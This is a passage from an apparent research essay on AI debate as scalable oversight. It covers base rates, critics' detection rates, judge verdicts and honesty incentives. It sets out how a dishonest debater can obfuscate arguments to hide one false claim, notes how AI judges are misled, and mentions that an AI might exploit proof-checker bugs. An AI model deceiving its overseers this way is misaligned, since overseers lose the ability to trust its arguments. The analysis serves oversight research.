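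Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Compiling one seems to require knowing which of the expert's past answers were right, but Goldman answers that a question can be out of a novice's reach at one time and easy at another. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130. On that day, anyone outside in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't have diagnosed a fault can tell that the car now starts. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things, when a lucky guess is very unlikely, must know something that the novice doesn't. But Goldman admits that novices can get such records only occasionally; a juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to research the expert witnesses.

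Unlike a juror, a debate designer can measure how often a debater is right by testing it on thousands of practice questions with known answers. But the two debaters are often copies of the same model, so they have the same record, and it gives the judge no reason to prefer one. In that case, the record can only show how often the model is right in a particular role, such as proposing an answer for its opponent to attack.

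A track record also covers only questions that someone can settle. Astronomers use the same method to predict an eclipse next year and one in 2130, so success with the first is evidence about the second. Debaters may not be so consistent. Questions with an answer key tend to be shorter and more familiar. Developers can also train a model on them by rewarding correct answers, whereas on other questions they can reward only what convinces the judge. A model could therefore learn to be accurate on questions people can check but only persuasive on the rest, and the judge could not use its excellent record on the first kind to estimate how often it is right on the second.

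A better record would include only practice questions where the judge could not check the argument without the answer key. A debater might be right on 95% of all practice questions but on only 60% of these. The 60% is more relevant, though it still comes from questions with known answers.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct way to find the base rate is to take a random sample of unchecked arguments and do whatever is necessary to determine whether each one is correct. Experts might spend months on each argument, or run the experiment whose result it predicts.

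Suppose auditors settle 60 arguments and none is correct. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of drawing 60 wrong arguments in a row would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6%. The designer can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of such arguments are correct, which is the figure the bloggers at experimentalmath.info presumed. As a rule of thumb, when every argument in a sample is wrong, the upper limit is three divided by the sample size. Lowering the limit to 1% therefore takes about 300 audits, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. The rule is inaccurate for very small samples, so their limits must be calculated exactly. If all three arguments in a sample of three are wrong, the upper limit is 63%.

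Auditing a sample of arguments gives a reliable base rate only if the sample is random and comes from the arguments the judge will face. If auditors pick arguments that look suspicious, they will underestimate the share that are correct. They also have to be able to determine whether each sampled argument is correct. If they show that 54 of 60 are wrong and can't resolve the other six, anywhere from none to a tenth of the sample could be correct. Those six are probably the hardest arguments in the sample, and so the most like those a judge can't check.

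Obfuscated arguments can also fool auditors, who may look for the error and not find it. Checking the conclusion by another method is safer, because an argument for a false conclusion contains an error even if the auditors can't find it. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion, so the share of true conclusions is an upper limit on the share of correct arguments.

### When the truth never comes out

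Audits cannot settle some questions, such as what would have happened under a policy that no government tried. Estimating the base rate from the judge's past verdicts instead would count as wrong any correct argument that the judge rejected, as happened with Heegner's proof. If 20 out of 100 unchecked arguments are correct and the judge rejects all 100, the tally will count all 100 as wrong, and the rule will appear never to have made a mistake.

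A tally should count unsettled arguments as neither correct nor wrong. If 30 out of 100 have proved wrong and nobody knows about the other 70, the share of correct arguments is somewhere between zero and 70%. That range is too wide to justify a verdict either way. To narrow it, the designer has to use the rate from questions that do get settled and assume that the unsettled ones are similar, which can't be tested with the data.

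### Why debate experiments don't supply a rate

Researchers have run many debates on questions with known answers, but most of these experiments don't provide a base rate for a new question, because their designers decide in advance how many of the answers are correct. In OpenAI's physics debates, for example, half of the debaters were wrong by design. This makes the results easy to interpret, because a judge who guesses will be right half the time, but it doesn't show how often debaters would be wrong if they chose their own answers.

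Medical researchers face the same limitation when they recruit 100 people with a disease and 100 without it. They can find out how common a cough is in each group, but not how common the disease is. Suppose a debate experiment has 100 correct and 100 wrong arguments, and the judge cannot check 30 of the correct ones and 60 of the wrong ones. Two-thirds of the arguments the judge cannot check are wrong. Now suppose debaters choose their own answers and are right nine times out of ten. At the same rates, out of 1,000 arguments, the judge would be unable to check 270 correct ones and 60 wrong ones. Fewer than a fifth of those would be wrong, so a judge who rejected them all would mostly be rejecting correct arguments.

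Experiments in which the model chooses its own answer, such as Google DeepMind's training run on competition mathematics, do produce a rate. But that run's accuracy figures measure the share of all the solver's solutions that were correct, not the share among those the judge couldn't check, and they changed during training.

### Putting the evidence into words

Even if the data exist, a judge may have trouble using them. Barnes told Filan that debate is bad at extracting rules of thumb that have worked on all the data a model has seen. If a debater appeals to such a rule, the judge would have to go through the data to check it, and can't do that in every debate. "Most arguments like this one turn out to be wrong" is such a rule, and a debater may have learned it from a million examples that the judge has never seen.

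*Imitative generalization*, which Barnes discusses as an addition to debate, is an attempt to get such knowledge out of the data and into a form that people can use. Paul Christiano, another of the original proposers of debate, introduced the idea in 2020 as "learning the prior". It starts with settled cases, which here might be ten thousand arguments whose correctness is known. An AI system writes notes about them, such as "arguments that multiply many rough estimates usually fail". A person judges how plausible the notes are in themselves, and then uses them to predict which arguments were correct. The system searches for the notes, z, that give the highest total for:

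log P(z) + the sum, over all the settled cases, of log P(outcome given the argument and z)

Both probabilities are the person's own estimates. The first term penalises notes the person finds far-fetched, and the second favours notes that lead to good predictions. Since nobody could work through every case for every draft of the notes, a model trained to imitate the person makes most of the judgements. The judge can then apply the best notes to new arguments.

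Developers could instead train a model directly to predict which arguments are correct, but then nobody would know what it was relying on. If wrong arguments in the data contained more spelling mistakes, the model might have learned to rely on those, which wouldn't help against a debater that spells correctly. With imitative generalization, a person who saw that rule in the notes could object to it, so a person's judgement governs how lessons from old cases apply to new ones.

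The method still needs settled cases to learn from, so it can't create a base rate for questions whose answers are never established. Good notes might also be too long for one person to read. The judge would then need AI help to consult them, possibly through another debate, and could face unchecked arguments about what the notes imply.

### How a rate goes out of date

In 2025, someone who announced a scientific breakthrough made with an AI chatbot was very probably wrong, because many people had convinced themselves of false discoveries with a chatbot's encouragement. The supposed proof of P ≠ NP with the empty Coq theorem was a typical example.

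A judge who kept relying on that experience would have been badly wrong in 2026. In July, Howlett (2026) reported in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a conjecture about networks that had been open for more than 50 years. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 problems. One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. A proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic's models followed on November 20, and three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

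The Unique Games paper shows several of the warning signs on Aaronson's 2008 list. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Many of its citations were irrelevant, and it relied on earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her reaction but says he is "pretty sure" that the paper is a proof, because it comes with a certificate from Lean, a proof checker like Coq. His list was based on experience with human authors, and it gave the wrong result for this paper.

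The new rate is harder to estimate. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but that is a minimum, since hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs by then. The manuscripts were also a selected sample. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the published results covered only about 9% of them, whereas a debater who has to answer every question can't leave any out.

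These successes also don't show that strangers with chatbots have become more reliable. A company that publishes selected results from its strongest model, many with certificates, is a very different source from a member of the public with a chatbot and a theory. In 2025 a judge might reasonably have put both in one class, AI-written breakthroughs, but by late 2026 that class was clearly too broad.

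Experts have changed what they pay attention to. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026), a rumour that an AI system had proved the Unique Games Conjecture was enough to make three computer scientists rush out a major result. Aaronson now relies heavily on certificates. The Riemann proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code, far too many for anyone to read. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson acknowledges that bugs in Lean have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such weaknesses. He still bets that the proof will stand, because no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting so far, while several without certificates had. This is still a base-rate argument, but it uses the narrower class of AI results with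 Lean certificates and favours accepting the proof rather than rejecting it.

Aaronson has also begun to dismiss objections the way he once dismissed proofs. After the VP ≠ VNP results, he wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that he would gladly hear about real technical problems from experts, but had no more patience for people who seize on details such as unused Lean code to declare a proof false. A debate judge may need to do something similar, because an attacker's claim that an argument contains an error can also be impossible to check, and such claims have their own base rate.

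Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP itself has barely changed. He lowered it from 97% to 95% when AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related conjecture that solving 3SAT takes exponential time, and raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proofs. But the base rate, which measures how often a certain kind of author is right, changed quickly.

Training changes debaters faster than mathematicians change. If an audit of 60 arguments takes three months, the debater that wrote them may have changed so much by the time the results arrive that the measured base rate no longer applies. A designer would have to pause training during the audit, or keep auditing new samples and give the old ones less weight.

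## Turning a base rate into a verdict

Besides the base rate for an argument's class, the judge knows that an opponent attacked this particular argument without showing an error. How much this matters depends on the *detection rate*, the chance that the opponent finds a real error and shows it to the judge.

Suppose debaters make 1,000 arguments, of which 50 are correct, and opponents expose 90% of the wrong ones. That removes 855 of the 950 wrong arguments and leaves 95. The judge now has 145 unrefuted arguments, of which 50 are correct, or about 34%. With p for the base rate and s for the detection rate, and assuming that nobody ever refutes a correct argument, the general formula is:

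P(correct given no error shown) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

If opponents find a share s of errors, surviving their attack multiplies the odds that an argument is correct by 1/(1 − s). A detection rate of 90% multiplies the odds by ten. If half of the arguments are correct to begin with, the odds rise from 1:1 to 10:1, and an unrefuted argument is 91% likely to be correct. With the same starting odds but a detection rate of 5%, the probability is only 51%, so the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate.

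The p in this formula is the share of arguments that were correct before anyone attacked them. An audit of unchecked arguments measures the share that are correct among those that survived an attack, so it already includes the attack's effect. If such an audit finds that 5% are correct, the judge should use 5%. Putting that figure through the formula would count the opponent's failure twice and raise the estimate to 34%.

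### How obfuscation removes the evidence

A debater who obfuscates an argument lowers the detection rate, s. When s reaches zero, the formula gives back p, and the judge knows only the base rate. In the earlier example of an argument with a thousand steps and one error, a judge who checks five steps at random has a detection rate of 0.5%. If p is 5%, passing this check raises the chance that an argument is correct to 5.02%.

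An average detection rate can hide this. Suppose half of all arguments are correct. Half of the wrong ones contain ordinary mistakes, which opponents find 90% of the time, and the other half are obfuscated, with errors that nobody finds. Out of 1,000 arguments, 500 correct ones survive, along with 25 that contain ordinary mistakes and 250 that are obfuscated. An unrefuted argument is then 65% likely to be correct, but a judge who had measured s only on ordinary mistakes would have estimated 91%.

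Random checks can sometimes guarantee a minimum detection rate, even against a debater who is trying to deceive the judge. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an AI system that proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every condition the schedule must meet, such as a speaker's two sessions not overlapping, and checks randomly chosen conditions against fixed records. If the list has 100 conditions and one is violated, each check has a 1% chance of landing on it, whatever the AI system says. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, 20 checks will detect the violation about 17% of the time, and reaching 95% takes more than 300 checks.

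Zhang and colleagues set the number of checks so that a false claim has at most a chosen probability of being accepted, say 5%. An advantage of this method is that it needs no base rate. But a judge who wants to know what fraction of accepted claims are true still needs one. If only 5% of all claims are true, and the test accepts every true claim and 5% of the false ones, about 51% of accepted claims are true.

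### How sure the judge should be

The probability doesn't determine the verdict until someone says what the mistakes cost. Suppose that accepting a correct argument brings a benefit, accepting a wrong one does harm, and rejecting an argument does neither. Accepting is worthwhile on average if the probability that the argument is correct exceeds:

harm / (harm + benefit)

For example, if a change to a company's software would save $10,000 if the argument for it is correct and cost $90,000 if it is wrong, the threshold is 90%. An argument that is 91% likely to be correct passes, and those at 51% and 34% fail. But if the argument recommends a cheap experiment whose possible gain is three times its possible loss, the threshold is 25%, so a judge should accept even the argument at 34%, although it is probably wrong.

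A low base rate is very hard to overcome when the threshold is high. Raising an argument's probability of being correct from 5% to 90% requires a detection rate of at least 99.4%, which would take about 570 checks for the conference schedule.

Sometimes the judge can also decline to decide. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to identify a doubtful one, so that somebody can deal with it separately. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.2 for declining, the machine should name its best guess only when that guess is at least 80% likely to be right. Chow called declining a "reject", but it leaves the question open, whereas someone usually loses when a debate judge rejects an argument.

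### How often AI critics find the error

Recent experiments let us estimate s for AI systems. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The researchers could check every solution against hidden tests or the correct answer.

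The table gives the rates calculated from their counts. The last column shows the share of solutions endorsed by the critic that were correct. This corresponds to the formula's result, adjusted for correct solutions that the critic wrongly opposed.

| Proposer and critic | Task | Solutions correct (p) | Wrong solutions opposed (s) | Correct solutions opposed | Endorsed solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
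| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 63% | 78% | 1% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 61% | 49% | 3% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | 74% | 73% | 5% | 91% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programming | 68% | 47% | 4% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65% | 63% | 16% | 81% |

The critics missed between a fifth and a half of the wrong solutions, even though the solutions were fairly short and no proposer had been trained to hide mistakes. If proposers deliberately obfuscated, s would presumably be lower. Most of these solutions were also correct, so a judge who rejected every unrefuted one would mostly reject correct work.

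A critic may also find an error and fail to convince the judge of it. In one programming problem, the critic pointed out that the program gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, endorsed the program with 99% confidence, based on the false claim that it had a special case for zero. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a critic to convince the judge of the truth, and it got better at this only slowly.

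### When debate helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the proposer argues for its solution and there is no critic. They score judges by *macro-F1* because accuracy can overstate the skill of a judge who agrees with everything. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge who always says "correct" has an accuracy of 60.8%. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for correct solutions and one for wrong ones. Each score combines the share of those solutions that the judge identified with how often the judge was right when using that label. The judge who always says "correct" gets 0.76 for correct solutions and zero for wrong ones, so 0.38 overall.

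Replacing consultancy with debate raised macro-F1 from 0.77 to 0.91 when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 0.62 to 0.77 when Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, and from 0.69 to 0.83 when Qwen3.5-35B judged Qwen3.5-122B. The Qwen3.5 gain halved when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, because consultancy then scored higher. Debate made no clear difference for gpt-oss-20B or for the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B.

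*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by the same researchers, added competition mathematics and reported gains for five of eight pairings. In one of these, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.75 on mathematics with debate and 0.68 with consultancy, but it also scored 0.75 when it saw only the solution. Hearing the proposer argue had lowered its score, and adding the critic only brought it back to 0.75.

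A commenter on the update objected that macro-F1 is higher for a judge who accepts and rejects about equally often, so debate could look better than consultancy even if both sets of verdicts were random. The researchers replied that plain accuracy also rose in all five of those pairings, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. Youden's J, which is zero for any judge who guesses, rose in all five too, so the gains are real, though some are small.

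Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge can check what the critic says. On one problem about building a tree-shaped network, the critic argued that the program accepted impossible requests. Qwen3.5-35B rederived the critic's claim, built a test case that neither debater had mentioned, and reversed its earlier endorsement. Weaker judges tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done some checking of its own at least 67% of the time in consultancy, but at most 31% of the time in debate. An AI reviewer produced these figures and no person spot-checked them, but the drop is large.

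Even the better judges may rely heavily on the critic. Qwen3.5-35B correctly classified about 88% of programming solutions when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from problem difficulty, since critics make more mistakes on hard problems, but the researchers suspect that much of it comes from the judge accepting the critic's claims without checking them. If so, a judge's detection rate can't be much better than the critic's.

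### Which way judges lean

Judges in these experiments were usually too willing to accept solutions. In 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats that Elasky and colleagues tested, at least 70% of the judge's mistakes were accepting wrong solutions. Telling judges to reject more would correct this. But when Opus 4.5 saw only a solution to a puzzle, with no arguments, it rejected correct solutions in 21% of cases and accepted wrong ones in 16%, so telling it to reject more would have made its judgments worse.

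The difficulty of the questions matters at least as much as the judge's general leaning. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of the answers that were right from the start and 15% of those that were wrong. Overall, 76% of the answers were right, compared with 94% of those Haiku accepted. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones. There, 19% of all answers were right, compared with 15% of those it accepted. That difference could be chance, but there is no sign that Haiku's acceptance made an answer more likely to be right. A designer who relied on the detection rate from the easier test when using the judge on the harder one would have been badly misled.

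People have leanings too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose judges so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help. That is a useful improvement, but still only a little better than chance on questions with two possible answers. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance. AI judges may also favour an answer because of where it appears, a bias that *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found to be stronger in debate than in other formats.

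None of these judges had a base rate to apply, and judges with such varied leanings probably wouldn't apply one consistently. A designer could ask the judge only whether anyone has shown an error, then combine the answer with the base rate separately.

### Rejecting one answer favours the other

When mathematicians dismiss a proof that P ≠ NP, they don't conclude that P = NP. Aaronson bet against Deolalikar's proof even though he believed its conclusion. But in a debate between two answers, a judge who rejects one side's argument normally has to rule for the other side.

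Suppose the debaters defend opposite answers, each equally likely to be true, with arguments too long to check. An argument for a false answer is always wrong, and only one in ten arguments for a true answer is correct, so the base rate of correct arguments is 5%. A judge who considers each argument alone will reject both, because each is 95% likely to be wrong. But one of the answers must be true. If the arguments are of the same kind, with the same detection rate, each answer is still 50% likely to be true, and the low base rate gives no reason to prefer either.

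The rule can even favour the worse-supported answer. Suppose the first debater shows an error in the second debater's short argument, while the detection rate for the first debater's own argument is zero and the other figures are as before. The first answer is now slightly more likely to be true, at about 53%, because the second debater's argument had a one-in-ten chance of being correct and turned out to be wrong. A judge who applied base-rate rejection to the first argument would still rule for the second answer, even though its only argument has been refuted.

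A difference in detection rates can separate two unchecked arguments. Suppose half of the arguments for true answers are correct, and opponents would find 90% of errors in the first debater's kind of argument but none in the second's. Neither debater has shown an error in the other's argument. If the first answer is true, its argument has a 55% chance of surviving, made up of a 50% chance that it is correct and a 5% chance that it is wrong but the opponent missed the error. If the first answer is false, its argument has only a 10% chance of surviving. The second argument survives in either case, so the odds are 5.5 to 1 in favour of the first answer, or about 85%. The honest debater's primality proof in the RSA-2048 example has roughly this advantage.

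The problem is milder when a proposer defends one claim and a critic attacks it, because rejection can mean only that the proposer hasn't established the claim. Zhang and colleagues' protocol rejects any claim if time runs out, and they note that this doesn't show the claim is false. In training, though, the critic still gets the reward.

### A verdict of "undecided"

The judge could be allowed to leave the question open. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), the judge can find a criticism or the reply to it valid, or mark the exchange as unresolved. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge gave a probability for each answer and lost points for every extra round, to discourage prolonging a debate that was no longer informative. A judge who had checked neither side's argument could then honestly report 50% for each answer.

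This works well for someone who only wants advice. In training, the designer also has to choose the reward for an undecided debate. Suppose each side gets 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, and 0.5 for an undecided verdict. Suppose also that a dishonest debater would win only 10% of debates by arguing plainly, but can always force an undecided verdict by obfuscating. Obfuscating then raises its average reward from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowers the honest opponent's from 0.9 to 0.5. Training would therefore teach debaters to obfuscate when they would otherwise probably lose.

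If both sides get zero reward for an undecided verdict, the dishonest debater does better by arguing plainly, which has an expected reward of 0.1. But an honest debater also gets zero if its only argument is long or if its opponent obfuscates anyway. Leaving undecided debates out of training doesn't solve the problem either, because the dishonest debater can still obfuscate to avoid a probable loss.

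The designer could instead send undecided debates to experts who find out which answer is true, much as Chow's machine passes doubtful characters on. The debater defending the false answer would then lose. But experts have limited time, and debaters can produce undecided debates far faster than experts can settle them.

### Paying liars and honest debaters the same

Even when the base rate gives an accurate verdict, it may be a bad basis for reward. Courts have a similar problem. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) starts with a standard example in which a bus causes harm. If a witness who is right 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, a court may rely on that testimony. If the only evidence is that the company owns 70% of the buses in the area, courts usually refuse to find against it, although the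 probability is the same.

One difference is that the witness's testimony is *sensitive* to the truth. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, and the court would have reached a different finding. The company's share of the buses would have been the same either way. Similarly, someone with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket can safely assume that it has lost, but doesn't know this until they see the winning numbers.

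When opponents detect most errors, the lack of a refutation is sensitive evidence that an argument is correct, since the opponent would probably have exposed an error if there had been one. The base rate of wrong arguments is not sensitive in this way, because it would be about the same whether or not this particular argument was wrong.

Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should care about this for its own sake. They argue that if you were choosing a legal system for your children to live under, you should pick the one that convicts fewer innocent people, even if its verdicts fall short of knowledge. They object to statistical evidence because of its effect on incentives, extending an argument that the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico made about character evidence. Suppose nearly everyone at a stadium got in without paying, and a court will convict anyone who was there on that basis alone.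 If John goes in, the court will convict him whether or not he buys a ticket, so he has no reason to buy one.

In debate, the incentive to be honest is the difference between how often correct and wrong arguments win. If the judge accepts every argument that nobody refutes, a correct one always wins and a wrong one wins with probability 1 − s, so the difference is s. If the judge rejects every unchecked argument in a class, correct and wrong ones all lose, so the difference is zero. The difference is also zero if the judge uses the base rate to accept every argument in a class, because they all win.

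So obfuscation, by lowering s, removes both the judge's evidence and the debaters' incentive to be honest. When s is near zero, accepting unrefuted arguments doesn't encourage honesty either, and it gives liars the full reward. Rejecting them on the base rate at least makes lying worthless. A court that convicted everyone in the stadium would still give John no reason to buy a ticket, but it would give him a good reason to stay at home. A debater has the same reason to avoid the whole class of arguments, whether or not its own would have been correct.

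The analogy is also weaker because John can't change how many other people pay, whereas a model in training may write every argument in the class. If it became more honest, the base rate would rise and the judge would eventually start accepting its arguments. Enoch and colleagues concede a similar point about repeat offenders, since using someone's record against them gives them a reason not to acquire one. However, training usually rewards each debate separately. In an audit of 300 arguments, one more correct argument raises the measured rate by a third of a percentage point, and only after the debater has lost. The debater therefore gets almost no reward for raising the rate, even though the developer benefits from it.

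In that respect the developer is more like the Blue Bus Company than like John. A company can train its drivers better or shorten their shifts, and Enoch and colleagues accept that the effect of statistical evidence on such decisions is an open question. In *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan (2021) argue that the earlier discussion of incentives goes wrong in important ways, and that the case for basing liability on statistics is much stronger in some civil cases. A rule that rejected long arguments from a developer's model until audits showed that most were correct might likewise give the developer a good reason to improve the model, even though it would give the model no such incentive within a single debate.

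The incentive objection also matters less once training is over. The verdict no longer changes the debaters' behavior in later debates, and someone who asks a trained model about one drug mainly wants the right answer. Enoch and colleagues allow that relying on statistics may not be suspect at all when people are deciding how to allocate resources. A mathematician who leaves a stranger's proof unread is making that kind of decision.

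During training, a designer could restore some of the incentive to be honest by auditing a small random sample of the arguments the judge would otherwise reject, and letting the correct ones win. If auditors examine 5% of them and reach the right result, a correct argument wins 5% of the time and a wrong one never does. Making the reward for those wins twenty times as large would raise the average reward for a correct argument to what it would be if the judge could check them all, but such rare rewards would make training slower and noisier. Courts accept DNA evidence although it is partly statistical, and Enoch and colleagues point out that a person planning a crime can hardly ever know whether the DNA found at the scene will match their own. A debater who can't predict which arguments the auditors will examine has a similar reason to be honest in all of them.

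## When debaters choose how complex an argument is

The share of long arguments that are wrong depends on the debaters who write them. If the judge starts rejecting long arguments, training will favour debaters who write shorter ones, and the old base rate may no longer apply. How useful the rule remains depends on how easily a dishonest debater can hide an error in an argument of the length the judge prefers.

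### A recipe for hiding one false claim

Barnes and Christiano give a general way to build an obfuscated argument. The debater starts with an answer, which may or may not be true, and picks a smaller claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The smaller claim should give the answer real support and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both statements in the same way.

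An example from formal logic shows why this hides the error so well. Say the debater wants to defend F, which is false. It picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and that neither debater can settle, for instance that some digit of pi nobody has computed is even. It then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

In logic, an "if-then" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, claim 2 is false. If A is false, claim 1 is false and claim 2 counts as true. Either way, exactly one of the two claims is false, and neither debater knows which.

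In the next round, Barnes and Christiano's debater defends A by picking another uncertain statement, B, and claiming both "if B, then A" and "if that first claim is true, then A is true". Whether or not B is true, both claims are true when A is true, and exactly one is false when A is false. Splitting every claim this way therefore leaves the argument with only one false claim. A more obvious defense would be to claim B and "if B, then A", but B may be false even when A is true, so the debater might add an error to a part of the argument that had none. After ten rounds of this, about a third of the claims would be false on average, and a judge who checked 20 at random would almost certainly find a false one.

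Each round doubles the number of claims, so after ten rounds there are 1,024, and one of them is false. A judge who checks 20 at random will find it about 2% of the time. The honest debater knows that F is false but can truthfully say only that each claim has about a 0.1% chance of being wrong. After another ten rounds, there would be more than a million claims and still only one error.

Arguments about icebergs don't divide this neatly, and a debater using ordinary language can't guarantee that only one claim will be false. But one rule in the OpenAI experiments may have made a dishonest debater's task easier. The judge assessed each claim assuming that the same debater's earlier claims were true. This helped an honest opponent who knew that A and B could not both be true but didn't know which was false. It also let a dishonest debater accumulate false assumptions that made a false conclusion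 easy to defend.

The honest arguments in those experiments were not much easier to judge. Barnes and Christiano show two that each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to rule for the honest side on a single claim, which they call probably unreasonable. The honest debater would probably have lost with another argument, about icebergs, if the judge had examined claim 9, because the argument's author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations were available to support that claim.

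### How debaters defeat a rule against long arguments

Imagine 200 arguments that a judge can't check, of which 100 are honest and correct and 100 are dishonest and wrong. Some true answers have no short justification, so 40 of the honest arguments are long, as are 90 of the dishonest ones. A long argument is then correct 31% of the time and a short one 86% of the time, so the judge rejects long arguments and accepts short ones. At first this works well, because the judge rejects 90 of the 100 wrong arguments, but it also means rejecting 40 of the 100 correct ones.

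If the dishonest debaters match the honest ones by making 40 of their arguments long and 60 short, half of the arguments of each length are correct. The judge can then no longer use length to identify correct arguments, but the rule still rejects 40 honest arguments. Under this rule, the dishonest debaters would do even better by writing only short arguments.

| Dishonest arguments | Long arguments that are correct | Short arguments that are correct | Correct arguments rejected | Wrong arguments accepted |
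|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 long, 10 short | 40 of 130 (31%) | 60 of 70 (86%) | 40 | 10 |
| 40 long, 60 short | 40 of 80 (50%) | 60 of 120 (50%) | 40 | 60 |
| All short | 40 of 40 (100%) | 60 of 160 (38%) | 40 | 100 |

In the last row, every argument the judge rejects is correct. A designer who audited the long arguments would find no errors and might drop the rule, and the dishonest debaters would then go back to writing long arguments. The process can settle only when neither length gives dishonest debaters an advantage. In this example, that happens when they write long and short arguments in the same proportions as honest debaters.

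Economists have studied the same problem in certification. In *Complicating to Persuade?* (Perez-Richet and Prady, 2012), a seller with a good or bad product writes a report for a certifier and chooses how complex to make it. A more complex report takes more effort to understand. The certifier sees how complex the report is, chooses how closely to study it, and then approves or rejects the product. Perez-Richet and Prady assume that bad sellers can use any level of complexity that good sellers would be willing to use. If only good sellers used a certain level, the certifier would approve every product with a report at that level, and bad sellers would copy it. So good and bad sellers end up using the same level, and the certifier learns nothing about quality from complexity alone.

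The certifier's leaning still affects which level they use. With p as the share of good products, Perez-Richet and Prady say that a certifier leans towards rejection when:

(1 − p) × cost of approving a bad product > p × cost of rejecting a good one

A certifier who leans towards rejection gets simpler reports. A more complex report would leave the certifier knowing less, and the certifier would respond by demanding stronger evidence. Both effects would hurt good sellers, so they simplify their reports, and bad sellers have to do the same. A certifier who leans towards approval becomes more lenient when a report is hard to understand, so good sellers may prefer to make it more complex.

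This is a point in favour of a sceptical judge. Judges lean towards rejection when few arguments are correct or when mistakes do serious harm, and this should encourage debaters to simplify. The AI judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments accepted too many wrong solutions, which might encourage debaters to make their arguments more complex. However, the certifier in the model can always learn something by studying a report more closely, whereas a judge who reads another hundred claims of an obfuscated argument learns almost nothing. The model also has no opponent who attacks the report.

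Simplicity isn't a reliable sign of quality either. *The Good, the Bad and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2021) models a buyer who can misjudge a product even after studying it. If the buyer would accept the product without studying it, the designer of a good product has a reason to make it complex, because a buyer who studied it might reject it by mistake. If the buyer would refuse the product without studying it, the designer of a bad product has a reason to make it simple, so that the buyer studies it and might accept it by mistake.

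Asriyan and colleagues find that products become more complex and better when the designer's interests are closer to the buyer's, but more complex and worse when demand rises. So if long arguments became more common in debates, a debate designer couldn't tell from this alone whether they had become more or less reliable. Similarly, according to Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, managers use complexity in company reports to obscure in some cases and to inform in others.

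### Why an honest debater can't always simplify

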